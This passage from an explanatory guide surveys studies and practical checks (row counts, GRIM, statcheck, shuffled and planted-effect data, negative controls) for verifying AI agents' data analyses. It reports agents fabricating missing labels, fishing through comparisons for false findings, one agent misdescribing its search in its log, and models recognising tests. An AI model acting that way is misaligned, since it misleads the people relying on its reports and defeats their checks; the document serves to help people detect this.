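A larger experiment gives better evidence that layout can help. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 university students AI solutions to school maths problems. Each student judged ten solutions, nine of which contained a planted error.

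| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Located the faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| One step at a time, with key numbers highlighted | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Diagram of the steps | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The middle column is less impressive than it looks, because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%. Locating the faulty step is a harder test, and the improvement on it was larger. But the students already understood the maths, and the problem on the screen contained everything they needed to check the answer. A head teacher reading about a statistical model usually has neither advantage.

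Experiments on actual data work are smaller. In *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026), 15 people used an agent to build prediction models, and nine of them had limited technical experience. Those nine succeeded in one of six attempts when they had only the agent's raw log. They succeeded in five of six with layered summaries and automatic warnings, and did equally well with MUSE, a tool that also helped them question and repair individual steps. Every failed attempt in the study lasted the full 30 minutes allowed, so the summaries may have helped people finish on time more than they helped them find errors.

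Participants usually acted on warnings that came with a clear fix, such as testing a model in more than one way. They left unresolved most of the warnings that required knowledge of the subject, much as the marketing professionals had failed to mention holidays.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) tested a spreadsheet agent that pauses after each important step so the user can question or change it. Across 16 users, sessions with this agent revealed an average of 2.12 problems, compared with 1.75 for an ordinary agent, but the count includes problems that the tool itself flagged. Users completed about half of the work correctly with either agent. They could explain the step-by-step agent's work in more detail. They also trusted it more, to the point that one user no longer felt the need to check as thoroughly.

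Planning with the agent had a similar result. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) gave 24 spreadsheet users an agent that asked clarifying questions and proposed an editable plan before it changed anything. The users preferred this agent to one that started work immediately, but the researchers found no notable difference between the finished workbooks.

### Claims that nobody compared with the results

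Even experienced people can overlook a gap between an explanation and the results beside it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) asked 20 professionals at a large technology company, including five data scientists, to predict which employees would leave, using an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The dataset did not record who had left, and the instructions said so.

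Left to itself, the agent typically invented the missing information. It labelled some employees as leavers using a formula based on other columns, then predicted those labels from the same columns. This is data leakage, and it made the resulting accuracy of 90% or more meaningless. Fifteen participants ended up with a working model, and 11 of those models had the flaw. None of the 11 participants noticed it, though four were among the more expert.

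The participants then reviewed a plan and a finished report for a different analysis, without AI help. This analysis was about how employees used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and how they worked together. The researchers had planted eight defects.

| Planted defect | Found in plan or report (of 20 people) | Found in report |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis excludes people who never used Copilot | 14 | 5 |
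| It relies on a single measure of use | 12 | 8 |
| It compares organisations but not job levels | 12 | 9 |
| It presents correlations to managers as a bar chart | 8 | 4 |
| It treats a correlation above 0.3 as a conclusion | 5 | 2 |
| The chart's scale makes tiny differences look dramatic | Report only | 3 |
| The text describes data cleaning that the code does not do | Report only | 0 |
| The text never mentions that there is almost no relationship | Report only | 0 |

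Reviewers could find the first five defects by reading the text, but to find the other three they had to compare the text with the code, the chart or the numbers. The first five also appeared in both documents, so reviewers had two chances to find them. That explains part of the difference in detection, but the gap remains when only the report is counted.

The last defect could be found without reading code. The correlations in the output were about −0.005, which is practically zero. The accompanying text explained what a high or a negative correlation would have meant, but not what the analysis had found. None of the 20 people, including the data scientists, noticed the defect.

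Readers who don't know what to look for need more than extra reading time. One designer kept going while admitting, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues". Understanding also takes time. After 30 minutes with the agent, the seven participants who best understood their own analysis had completed 30% of the required work on average, compared with 76% for the others.

*Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) argues that a board reading a polished but invalid AI analysis cannot tell it from a valid one. Hiring an expert reader may not solve this, since Miao and colleagues found that trained reviewers approved analyses that reached opposite conclusions.

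### Questions to put to the agent

In the Copilot exercise, 14 of 20 people objected to an exclusion that the text explicitly described. This suggests asking the agent to state what it left out, so that the reader can object to it. The other findings suggest further questions, but most of these are untested.

| Question | Why ask it | What the user studies tested |
|---|---|---|
| What did you leave out, and why? | Readers overlook what the text does not mention | Not tested as a question |
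| Which choice would change the answer most, and what would the answer be? | Readers rarely think of alternatives | Virk and Liu listed alternatives without their results, with mixed effects |
| What does this number mean in points, pupils or pounds? | People struggle to judge abstract measures | Not tested, though participants wanted concrete results |
| Which result supports this sentence, and is it close to zero? | Nobody noticed the missing conclusion about Copilot | Not tested |
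| What information did the data lack, and what did you use instead? | Agents may invent a substitute | Not tested |
| What do you need to know before you start? | The agent may otherwise guess | Kumar and colleagues found a better experience but no notable difference in the work |
| Does this meet all my requirements? | It is an easy question to ask | One of Ma and colleagues' participants asked it, and the leakage went unnoticed |

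Suppose the agent tells the head teacher that tutoring added 3 points. The head teacher can ask what the agent left out and which choice matters most. The agent should answer that it left out the 20 pupils who stopped attending, and that this choice matters most because including them lowers the effect to 1 point. The head teacher can judge both answers without knowing any statistics.

Writing a short list of things that could affect the result before opening the report may also help. The head teacher might note that some pupils left, some missed the test and some started with higher scores, then look for each point in the explanation. Nobody has tested this either, but it makes the head teacher think about the school before the technical language becomes a distraction.

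But if the agent included the two −99s in the average without noticing, it may honestly answer that it left nobody out. The head teacher has to look at the data instead of the explanation to find those two cells.

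## Which checks need no code?

The head teacher can find the two −99s by sorting the spreadsheet's gain column from smallest to largest, which puts them at the top. Checks like this need a spreadsheet, a calculator and some knowledge of the school.

Even people who can program often check AI-written code informally. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts in which researchers described how they used AI for a programming task and judged the result. Just over half mentioned running the code, but only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% a review by another person. The researchers' confidence in their checking was not reliably related to the methods they used.

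### Write down what to expect

Before reading the agent's report, the head teacher can write down what the data should look like: 100 pupils with a place, 98 without a place who took the final test, gains between about −20 and +30, and final tests in June. Guessing the effect of tutoring is less useful, because someone who hopes for 3 points will be reassured by a result of +3.

Comparing an AI's answer with the answer you expected is a useful check only if you form the expectation before reading the AI's explanation or code. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) watched 22 professional analysts check the work of an early AI assistant, OpenAI's Code Interpreter. In one task, the AI had to count the items bought in November that customers later returned, but it counted units instead of distinct products. One analyst used the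 AI's explanation and code to work out what answer to expect, then accepted the wrong answer because it matched.

The assistant in the study is out of date, but the study is still a close look at how people check such work. In 41 of 52 checks, the analysts started by asking what procedure the AI had followed. Once they suspected a problem, they often checked whether the data made sense, and some then went back to the code to find where a number came from.

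Some of the analysts' checks needed no code. One analyst thought 2,800 flights in a day was a lot, and another pointed out that *Jurassic World* is not a Bollywood film. A third noticed that a table's row count did not match a quick mental calculation, but the AI's answer was correct. A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask for an explanation and doesn't prove an error. The tasks involved only filtering, grouping and combining data, so the study doesn't show how well such checks work on statistical models.

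### Count the rows at every step

The head teacher can ask the agent to save the table as a separate spreadsheet after each step, then open each file and count the rows and any −99s. These counts can reveal both of the earlier mistakes, dropping the leavers and keeping the −99s.

| Saved table | Pupils with a place (expected) | Pupils without a place (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Original file | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |
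| After cleaning | 100 (100) | 100 (98) |
| Used for the final averages | 80 (100) | 100 (98) |

The 80 shows that 20 tutored pupils disappeared after the cleaning step. The 100 in the last column shows that the cleaning did not remove the two pupils who missed the test.

Row counts miss errors that cancel out. If the agent combines two files and loses five pupils but duplicates five others, the total stays the same, so it helps to count distinct names too. A table of the right size can also contain wrong values. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (O'Brien, 2025) mentions an earlier study in which a user accepted a table of incorrect summary statistics because it had the right shape.

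These counts must come from the files, not from the agent's summary. One scientist in O'Brien's study asked the AI how many rows a filter would leave, which a language model can answer without counting anything. Gu and colleagues advise analysts to keep track of which tables and charts the AI wrote and which ordinary software produced from the data.

The number also has to come from the right file. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) checked 256 numerical claims in papers from *Into the Unknown*, the test in which nine agents carried out research projects. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A check that only looked for the number somewhere in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of these. At the school, the number 100 appears in the original file whether or not the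 agent later drops the leavers, so the head teacher needs the count from the table used to calculate the final averages.

### Totals, ranges, units and dates

A total is most useful when someone other than the agent has already worked it out. Suppose the tutoring company billed the school for 2,400 sessions, 28 for each of the 80 finishers and 8 for each of the 20 leavers. If the sessions in the final table add up to 2,240, some are missing. The total is only 7% short even though the 20 leavers, a fifth of the tutored pupils, have been left out, so a small gap can mean a large exclusion.

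Percentages should add up to 100, but the user has to know within which group. In another of Gu and colleagues' tasks, the AI's percentages added up to 100 within each genre of show when they should have added up to 100 within each language.

Checking the minimum and maximum reveals impossible values. A minimum of −99 is normal in the school's original file, but in the final table it means the agent has treated a missing-value code as a gain. The check fails if the code looks like a real value. If the office had typed 0 for a missed test, the two pupils would seem to have made no progress.

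A mistake in units doesn't always produce an impossible value. If the September test was out of 50 and the June test out of 100, a pupil who went from 30 to 60 has not improved, but the file shows a gain of 30. The mistake inflates the gains in both groups, so the difference between them may still look normal. The head teacher should look at each group's average as well as the effect.

A good first check on dates is to look at the earliest and latest values. Software that expects American dates will read 5/6 as 6 May instead of 5 June. That error is easy to spot if every pupil took the test in June, but not if the file covers the whole year.

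Column names can mislead an agent too. In a hotel task, the agent misread a column called "2021" as each hotel's rank in that year, when it was only a marker. Someone who knows the file can ask the agent to list what each column means and correct any mistakes.

### Follow a few pupils by hand

All the checks so far would miss a faulty sort that attached each gain to the wrong pupil within the same group, because the counts, totals and extremes would not change. To find this kind of error, the head teacher can pick a few pupils, work out each one's gain from the original file with a calculator, and compare it with the gain in the final table.

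Checking records picked at random usually finds common errors but can easily miss rare ones. The boundary error in the Moorfields eye study removed about 3% of the eyes. If an error affects 3% of records, ten random picks will miss it about 74% of the time (0.97 to the tenth power), and a 95% chance of finding it would require 99 picks.

Choosing awkward cases on purpose is more efficient. The school might follow one finisher, one leaver, one pupil with −99, one who joined mid-year and, if the analysis requires at least 10 sessions, one who attended exactly 10. The leaver would be missing from the final table, and so would the pupil with exactly 10 sessions if the agent had made the Moorfields mistake.

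Tracing might also have helped a scientist in O'Brien's study, who asked ChatGPT for code to process a signal. The code was supposed to merge events that came close together, but it never did. The scientist noticed nothing unusual until the interviewer asked. Following two neighbouring events to the output could have shown that they were still separate.

### Put a simple average beside the result

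The head teacher can check whether the report matches the final table by calculating each group's average gain from the table and subtracting one from the other. If the agent reports a simple difference of +3 but the saved table gives +1, either the report is wrong or the agent saved a different table.

When the agent has used a more complex model, the two figures don't have to agree. In the earlier list of eight specifications, the simple difference was +1.0, and adjusting for starting scores raised it to +2.3. The user should ask what caused the gap, especially if the two results point in opposite directions. But a bad adjustment can produce the same gap as a good one, so the user can't judge the adjustment from the gap alone.

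A chart should have one dot per pupil, so that the two −99s appear far below the other dots. A bar chart of the averages would hide them, because the untutored group's average of 0.96 looks unremarkable.

### Means that cannot exist

Readers can detect some errors from the report alone. The GRIM test (short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means") works because whole-number scores can produce only certain averages.

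Suppose the agent reports an average gain of 5.19 for a class of 28 pupils, and every gain is a whole number:

1. Multiply the average by the number of pupils: 5.19 × 28 = 145.32.
2. The real total must be a whole number, so try the nearest ones, 145 and 146.
3. Divide each by 28. The results are 5.18 and 5.21 after rounding, so an average of 5.19 is impossible.

The test can help you guess the mistake, but it doesn't identify it. An average of 5.19 is possible with 27 pupils, since 140 / 27 = 5.19, so the agent may have dropped a pupil without changing the class size in the report. The average may also be correct. If each pupil's figure is itself the average of three whole-number answers, the class has 84 answers, and 436 / 84 = 5.19.

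Brown and Heathers, who published the test in 2017, were able to apply it to 71 psychology articles. About half contained at least one impossible mean, and more than a fifth contained several.

GRIM is only useful for small groups, because with 100 whole-number scores, every average with two decimal places is possible. GRIM also can't detect bad data. The untutored pupils' average of 0.96 includes the −99s but still passes, because it is exactly 96 / 100.

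### Recalculating p-values

A free tool called statcheck does a similar check on p-values. *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* (Nuijten, 2018) gives the example "t(58) = 1.91, p < .05". The 1.91 is the test statistic, which here measures the difference between two groups relative to its uncertainty. The 58 is the degrees of freedom, which depends on the number of people. Together they give a p-value of .06, not below .05 as reported, so the result is not significant.

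Statcheck converts a document to plain text, searches for results in this format, recalculates each p-value and compares it with the reported one. It allows for rounding when it does this. For example, a reported t of 2.0 could be anything from 1.95 to 2.05, so statcheck flags the p-value only if no t in that range could produce it. Users can upload a PDF, Word or HTML file to the statcheck website without installing anything.

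Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on articles from eight psychology journals. Of the 16,695 articles with results it could read, 49.6% had at least one inconsistent p-value, and 12.9% had at least one inconsistency that changed whether a result counted as significant. Only 9.7% of all the p-values were inconsistent.

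Critics argue that many of the flags are false alarms. Researchers who run several tests often raise their p-values deliberately, to allow for the extra chances of a lucky result, and statcheck can flag this correction as an error. Schmidt (2016), in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, describes a report on one of his own papers in which four of the 18 flags were real mistakes and 14 were false alarms. Most of the false alarms came from a similar correction. Statcheck also doesn't detect when a paper leaves out a necessary correction.

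The tool's developers compared its results with manual checks in *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017). They found that it classified between 96.2% and 99.9% of results correctly, depending on the settings. They accepted that statistical corrections were more common than they had thought, but concluded that these did not explain the high error rates in psychology. Schmidt used counts from the same study to argue that the tool performs poorly.

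| | Real inconsistency | No inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 29 | 19 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 632 |

Both sides can use this table to support their case. The tool classified 661 of 685 results (96%) correctly, but a checker that never flagged anything would have scored 95%, because nearly all the results were consistent. Only 29 of the tool's 48 flags were correct, a precision of 60%. It caught 85% of the inconsistencies in the results it could read, but Schmidt estimates that this figure, its recall, falls to 52% when the 435 results it could not read are included.

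The tool was more precise in *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020), where 29 of its 34 flags were right and it missed no errors among the tests compared. How often it raises false alarms probably depends on how often researchers in a field correct their p-values.

The narrow format that statcheck requires is a bigger problem for someone checking an agent's report. *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (Böschen, 2024) found that a semicolon in place of a comma was enough to make statcheck miss a result. It also usually skips tables. A report to school governors may contain nothing statcheck can read unless the head teacher asks the agent to give the test statistic, degrees of freedom and p-value in the required format.

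A reader can do a rougher version of the same check with a calculator. The estimate of a difference is normally in the middle of its confidence interval, and the p-value is normally below 0.05 only if the 95% interval excludes zero. The result without the leavers passes both tests because +3 is midway between 0.9 and 5.1, and the interval excludes zero, which fits the p-value of 0.005. As Alfaqeeh and colleagues note, GRIM and statcheck test only whether reported numbers fit together. A bad analysis will therefore pass if the agent copies its results correctly.

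### Errors that pass every check

An analysis can use the wrong comparison group even when every individual number is correct. Suppose the school had given tutoring places to the pupils whose parents applied, instead of drawing lots, and the agent compared them with everyone else. The file could have the right number of pupils, sensible gains and correct dates, and every traced record could match. But the tutored pupils might have gained more because their parents also helped with homework.

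Even when a lottery decides which pupils get tutoring places, checking the number of pupils in the analysis can miss an unfair comparison. A head teacher who knows that 80 pupils finished the course might write down 80 as the expected count. If the agent then drops the pupils who left, the count matches, and the head teacher doesn't notice that the analysis compares only the finishers with the whole untutored group. The expected count has to follow from the estimand (the effect being estimated), which here means counting every pupil who won a place.

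These checks also don't show how many other analyses the agent tried before choosing one, or whether its formula includes a column it should leave out, like the injection count in the Moorfields study. Users can look for such errors by changing the data and seeing whether the result changes as it should.

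## What does a test on data with a known answer show?

A user who can't check a calculation can still check whether its result changes as expected when the data changes. The head teacher changes the spreadsheet in a way that should have a predictable effect, has the agent rerun the analysis, and compares the new result with the prediction. This test uses only the data and the result, so nobody has to read the code.

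### Change some rows and predict the result

Suppose the head teacher adds 5 points to the gain of every pupil who drew a tutoring place. The estimate should rise by 5. But it would also rise by 5 if the agent had dropped the 20 leavers, because the average of the other 80 goes up by 5 too.

A more revealing test is to add 5 points only to the leavers. This adds 20 × 5 = 100 points across 100 tutored pupils, so the estimate should rise by 1. If the agent dropped the leavers, the estimate will not change. A third test is to delete the two rows with −99, which should not change the estimate.

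| Change to the spreadsheet | Correct analysis (+1 before the change) | Leavers dropped (+3 before) | −99s read as gains (+3.04 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5 to everyone with a place | +6 | +8 | +8.04 |
| Add 5 to the 20 leavers only | +2 | +3 | +4.04 |
| Delete the two rows with −99 | +1 | +3 | +1 |

Each change exposes only the mistake it tests for, so the head teacher has to think about which pupils the agent might have mishandled.

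This method can also show whether a formula uses a column it should leave out. In the Moorfields eye study, someone could have scrambled the injection counts, which the plan said to leave out, and run the code again. If the hazard ratio had changed, that would have meant the code was using the counts somewhere.

For these tests, the head teacher needs the original program run on the changed file. An agent that starts the analysis afresh may make different choices, making the results harder to compare. Gunsilius and colleagues had their agents save a standalone program that reruns only the chosen analysis on another file with the same columns. A user can ask for such a program and have a fresh agent run it.

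### Shuffle the labels

Changing rows tests the calculation, but it doesn't show whether the agent tried 50 analyses and reported the most impressive one. To find that out, the head teacher needs data with nothing to find, and has to repeat the agent's whole job:

1. Copy the columns about tutoring (place, sessions attended, left early) to a new sheet, with a random number beside each row.
2. Sort the new sheet by the random numbers and paste the columns back beside the unchanged starting scores and gains. Each pupil now has a randomly chosen pupil's tutoring record, so any apparent effect is due to chance.
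3. Make 20 such copies and give each one to the agent in a new conversation, with the original request.

The head teacher has to shuffle the tutoring columns together, or the file will contain pupils who attended sessions without having a place. If the school had drawn lots separately in each year group, the head teacher should also shuffle within year groups. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, similarly shuffles labels only within matched sets of profiles, because shuffling across sets would break the matching.

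If the agent runs one main test per copy at the 5% level, a sound procedure gives about one significant result in 20 copies. It gives none 36% of the time and four or more only 1.6% of the time, so four or more significant results are a good reason to distrust the procedure. Three or fewer are only weak evidence that it is sound, because an agent that raised false alarms at twice the proper rate (10%) would produce four or more only 13% of the time.

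Shuffling also doesn't reveal the mistakes in the table above. The "leavers" in a shuffled file are random pupils, so dropping them favours neither group, and the −99s are about equally likely to end up in either group. All three versions of the tutoring analysis would therefore normally pass.

Researchers have long used shuffled labels, but they usually rerun a fixed calculation. *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* (2026) examines borrowing costs at Chinese companies that exaggerate their use of AI. It shuffled the treatment label 1,000 times, and no shuffle gave an estimate as extreme as the real one, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The paper also presents this as evidence against hidden differences between the companies, but the test can't show that because shuffling breaks the link between the label and those differences too.

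### A hundred trials with nothing to find

Gunsilius and colleagues tested what happens when the agent itself searches the data for a finding. They simulated 100 trials of an imaginary employment-support programme, each with 2,000 participants. The data covered nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, after 6 and 12 months, and the programme had no effect on any of them. They asked four agents to explore the data, provide "one compelling, defensible finding" and discuss how exploratory it was.

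| Agent | Reports with a significant main finding | Share of these whose opening gave no concrete reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 (98%) | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 (88%) | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 (74%) | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 (54%) | 35% |

The false findings came from the agent's search through many comparisons, not from errors in its code. When the researchers ran programs that GPT-6-Luna had written for similar trials on new data with no effect, the programs gave significant results 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, close to the expected 5%. Nine outcomes at two dates allow 18 comparisons, and 18 independent tests would produce at least one significant result 60% of the time, even without the subgroups the agent also tested.

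A neutral request would probably produce fewer false findings, but people do use words like "compelling" at work. GPT-6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also didn't slant their results when the researchers gave them the political beliefs from Miao and colleagues' experiment.

Sol, Sonnet and Opus adjusted nearly all their significant findings for the number of tests they had run, but none of the agents ever returned the adjusted p-value as the main result. Each agent gave it in the opening of at most a quarter of its reports.

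The adjustments were also erratic. On data about a minimum-wage rise, Sol counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When it repeated the job on samples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. An agent's count covers only the analyses it tried on one dataset, and it might have tried others if the data had been different.

### Correcting the p-value for the search

Gunsilius and colleagues instead measure how strongly the results influence the agent's choice. Suppose the agent reports an analysis with a p-value of 0.03, and imagine 100,000 datasets in which the effect is really zero:

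- By chance, this analysis gives a p-value of 0.03 or less in 3,000 of them.
- The agent chooses the analysis in 10,000 of the 100,000, or 10%.
- In the 3,000 datasets where the analysis looks this favourable, the agent chooses it more often, in 726, or 24.2%.

A reader sees this analysis only in the 10,000 datasets where the agent chooses it. The p-value is 0.03 or less in 726 of those (7.3%), so the corrected p-value is 0.073, and the result is no longer significant at the 5% level.

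The ratio of the two percentages, called λ (lambda), is 24.2 / 10 = 2.42. This means the agent picks the analysis 2.42 times as often when it looks favourable as it does overall. The corrected p-value is λ times the reported one. If λ is 1, the results did not influence the choice and the reported p-value needs no correction.

In practice, there is only one dataset, so the researchers estimate λ by replaying the agent on parts of it:

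1. The agent finishes its analysis and saves it as a program.
2. A computer draws many smaller random samples from the data and runs the program on each, which is cheap.
3. It sorts the samples into those where the p-value is at least as low as the reported one and those where it is higher.
4. Fresh copies of the agent receive the original request and one sample each. The researchers record how often they choose the same analysis in each group, and calculate λ from the two rates.

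The correction depends on five assumptions:

- The units in the data, such as people or whole countries, are independent of one another, and the samples are random. This rules out time series and most maps.
- The agent's code is correct, and the agent accurately describes its analysis and recognises when two analyses match.
- The p-value would be valid, at least in large samples, if someone had chosen the analysis in advance.
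- The agent favours good-looking results at least as strongly in the smaller samples as in the full data.
- The agent picks the analysis often enough for anyone to measure how often.

The user must also leave the request alone after seeing results, because the replays can't reproduce a person's reactions.

Gunsilius and colleagues call the second assumption "trust your agent", and it is the one a non-programmer has the most reason to doubt. If the agent includes the −99s in an average, the correction will adjust the p-value for the search but will not remove the −99s.

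### How many replays, and what they found

The table shows the researchers' main results with GPT-6-Luna. To create the "placebo" treatments, they shuffled the real treatment in data from two published studies and invented a treatment for a third.

| Data | Replays per analysis | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated programme, no effect | 640 | 98.0% significant | 5.1% significant |
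| Three real studies, placebo treatment | 240 | 97.1% significant | 5.9% significant |
| Simulated programme, planted effect of 6.2 percentage points | 240 | 100% significant | 49.5% significant |
| Simulated programme, planted effect of 9.6 percentage points | 240 | 100% significant | 87.9% significant |
| Immigration and support for welfare | 1,000 | p = 0.0123 | p = 0.0299 |
| Minimum wage and restaurant jobs | 3,000 | p = 0.025 | p = 0.043 |

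The correction nearly eliminated the excess of false findings, but it also removed some real ones. The planted effect raised employment after 12 months. The corrected analysis found the smaller effect 49.5% of the time, while a test of employment chosen in advance would have found it 78.8% of the time. The 100% rate before correction overstates the agent's success, because in 12 of the 99 datasets with the smaller effect, the agent reported a finding about an outcome that the programme had not affected.

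The simulated trials needed hundreds of replays because the agent rarely repeated its original choice. It picked its original analysis in about 10% of the samples where that analysis looked favourable and in 0.3% of the others. In 19 of the 99 datasets with no effect, the agent never picked its original analysis again, so λ could not be estimated. A simple selection rule is much easier to measure. With a known rule choosing among six outcomes, 25 replays in each group led to the same decision as the exact correction 96.2% of the time.

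In the immigration example, GPT-6-Luna tried six measures of support for welfare and chose the one about unemployment because it had "the clearest negative estimate". In its log, it also described the search as a breadth check and denied that the results were driving it. The λ was 2.42. The correction more than doubled the p-value but left it below 0.05, so correcting a finding does not always overturn it.

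For the minimum-wage example, the researchers gave the agents data on 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania and asked for the most statistically compelling finding. GPT-6-Luna, with a λ of 1.72, reported that New Jersey's minimum-wage rise had added about three employees per restaurant. Two stronger GPT models had slightly higher λ values, which put their corrected p-values just above 0.05. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a λ of 1.00 and usually declined to lead with the most compelling result, yet it had reported a false finding in 74 of the 100 empty trials. An agent's restraint on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that it will show restraint on another.

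This method is impractical for most schools. Each report in Miao and colleagues' experiment cost $1.68. At that price, 240 replays would cost about $400 and 3,000 would cost about $5,000. The school also has too few pupils. Most of the simulations used samples of one-tenth of the data, and a tenth of 200 pupils is 20, of whom about two would be leavers.

### Plant an effect as well

An agent that always answered "no effect" would pass every shuffled test. The head teacher can catch such an agent by taking the shuffled copies and adding 5 points to the score of every pupil now labelled as tutored, leaving any −99 alone because changing it to −94 would create a new error. The true effect is now 5, and a sound analysis should give an estimate between about 3 and 7 in 95% of the copies.

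With 200 pupils and the spread of gains in the example, a sound test would detect a planted effect of 5 points almost every time, but it would detect one of 2 points, the smallest worth paying for, a little less than half the time. If the agent misses a planted 2-point effect, the reason may be that the school has too few pupils, rather than a mistake in the analysis.

*Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) shows why an agent needs to be tested both on data that contains a signal and on data that doesn't. Four agents looked for a signal that predicts financial returns in both kinds of data. When there was no signal, all four reported finding one more often than a conventional statistical test did. Adding one sentence that specified a 5% significance level reduced false findings for the three commercial agents, but they also found fewer of the real signals,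 which a test using only data without a signal would have missed.

### Two sanity checks

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler use of shuffled data for yes-or-no questions. The agent analyses the real data many times, then analyses copies in which the researchers have shuffled every column separately, so that no column is related to any other. Each time, it answers on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

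In both sets of runs, the researchers also make changes that shouldn't affect a competent analyst, such as adding irrelevant columns, giving the columns generic names like "feature1", or stating a belief about the answer. The "Yes check" then tests whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. The "Overlap check" compares the answers on real and shuffled data, where an overlap of 0 means they are separate and 1 means they are indistinguishable. The overlap must be below 0.2 to pass, though the researchers leave this threshold to the user's judgment.

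They tested GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 datasets, with 100 real and 100 shuffled runs for each. These four show the range of results.

| Question | Average answer, real data | Average answer, shuffled data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a teacher's beauty affect student ratings? | 69.9 | 7.2 | 0.00 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 53.5 | 29.8 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 55.8 | 17.3 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
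| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 20.5 | 30.5 | 0.75 | Neither |

Five datasets passed both checks and six failed at least one. Five of the six failures are less serious, because the agent mostly answered no on those datasets. On the sixth, which asked about students per teacher, the agent answered yes on average without a clear enough difference from shuffled data. But most users run an agent once, and the agent answered yes in at least one run on each of the 11 datasets.

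The agent gave some of its yes answers on shuffled data because it misread its results. In one run on the affairs question, it obtained p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, which are no evidence of a relationship, but still answered yes with a score of 80 out of 100. In other runs, it tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value.

Asking an agent how stable an answer was did not work as a substitute for the checks. A second agent read each analysis and predicted how many of 100 reruns would give a more positive answer. The rank correlation between its predictions and the actual results was 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly.

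Rewolinski and colleagues found that eight of the 11 classifications settled within five to ten runs, few enough for a school to do. The mortgage question, where the average answer was barely above 50, took about 100 runs. The checks can't detect an error that the agent makes every time. If the agent drops the leavers in every run, it will find a clear benefit in the real data and none in the shuffled copies, and so pass both checks.

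### Outcomes that tutoring cannot change

A negative control can sometimes expose this sort of error. *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) describes negative controls as a way to detect and adjust for bias. One common negative control is an outcome that the treatment cannot have affected.

The pupils' gains from the year before the tutoring would make good test data for the school. The head teacher pastes them over this year's gains and has the saved program run again. Tutoring can't have affected gains made before it began, so the estimated effect should be about zero.

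Suppose that in the earlier year, the 80 pupils who would later finish tutoring gained 5 points on average, the 20 who would later leave gained 1, and the untutored pupils gained 4.2. With everyone included, the tutored group's average is (80 × 5 + 20 × 1) / 100 = 4.2, so the measured effect is zero. If the program drops the leavers, the average rises to 5, and the program shows an effect of 0.8 points in a year before the tutoring started.

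The same check can reveal an unfair comparison when the school gives places to pupils whose parents apply. If those pupils were already gaining more than others, the earlier year's data will show it. Shuffling the labels won't, because it spreads the pupils with keen parents across both groups. But the earlier year's data won't reveal the problem if the parents only began helping with homework this year.

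In a school this small, a gap of 0.8 could easily be chance. Medical researchers therefore often use many negative controls at once. *Evaluating the impact of instrumental variables in propensity score models* (2024) compares two blood thinners, dabigatran and warfarin, on 49 outcomes that neither drug should affect more than the other. The distance of the 49 estimates from "no difference" is a measure of the bias that remains after the usual adjustments.

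A badly chosen control can mislead. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) replies to critics in a dispute over whether scientists who use language models publish more. The critics had compared adopters of these models with a placebo group that was supposed to be unrelated to adoption. The reply found that adopters were 1.3 to 1.5 times as common in the placebo group as they should have been, so the placebo could pick up part of any real effect. A head teacher would have the same problem using "joined the homework club" as a fake treatment if many of the tutored pupils had joined.

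### Who prepares the files, and will the agent notice?

The head teacher can make all of these changes in a spreadsheet. Twenty shuffled copies would take an afternoon and cost about $34, at $1.68 per run. A colleague or a separate agent can prepare the files instead, as long as someone checks that each copy still has 100 pupils with places and the same list of gains, apart from any planted points. The agent under test shouldn't prepare the files, because it would know the answers. It should also have no access to the original file or earlier conversations.

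The altered files need to look ordinary, including their names, since a name like "shuffled_test_7" would reveal the test. In early replays by Gunsilius and colleagues, the agents noticed that the description of the data didn't match the smaller samples and spent part of the analysis trying to reconcile the two, so the researchers updated the sample sizes in the description.

Models are fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models judge whether records of AI conversations and tasks came from tests or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six models also differed between test prompts and real-use prompts.

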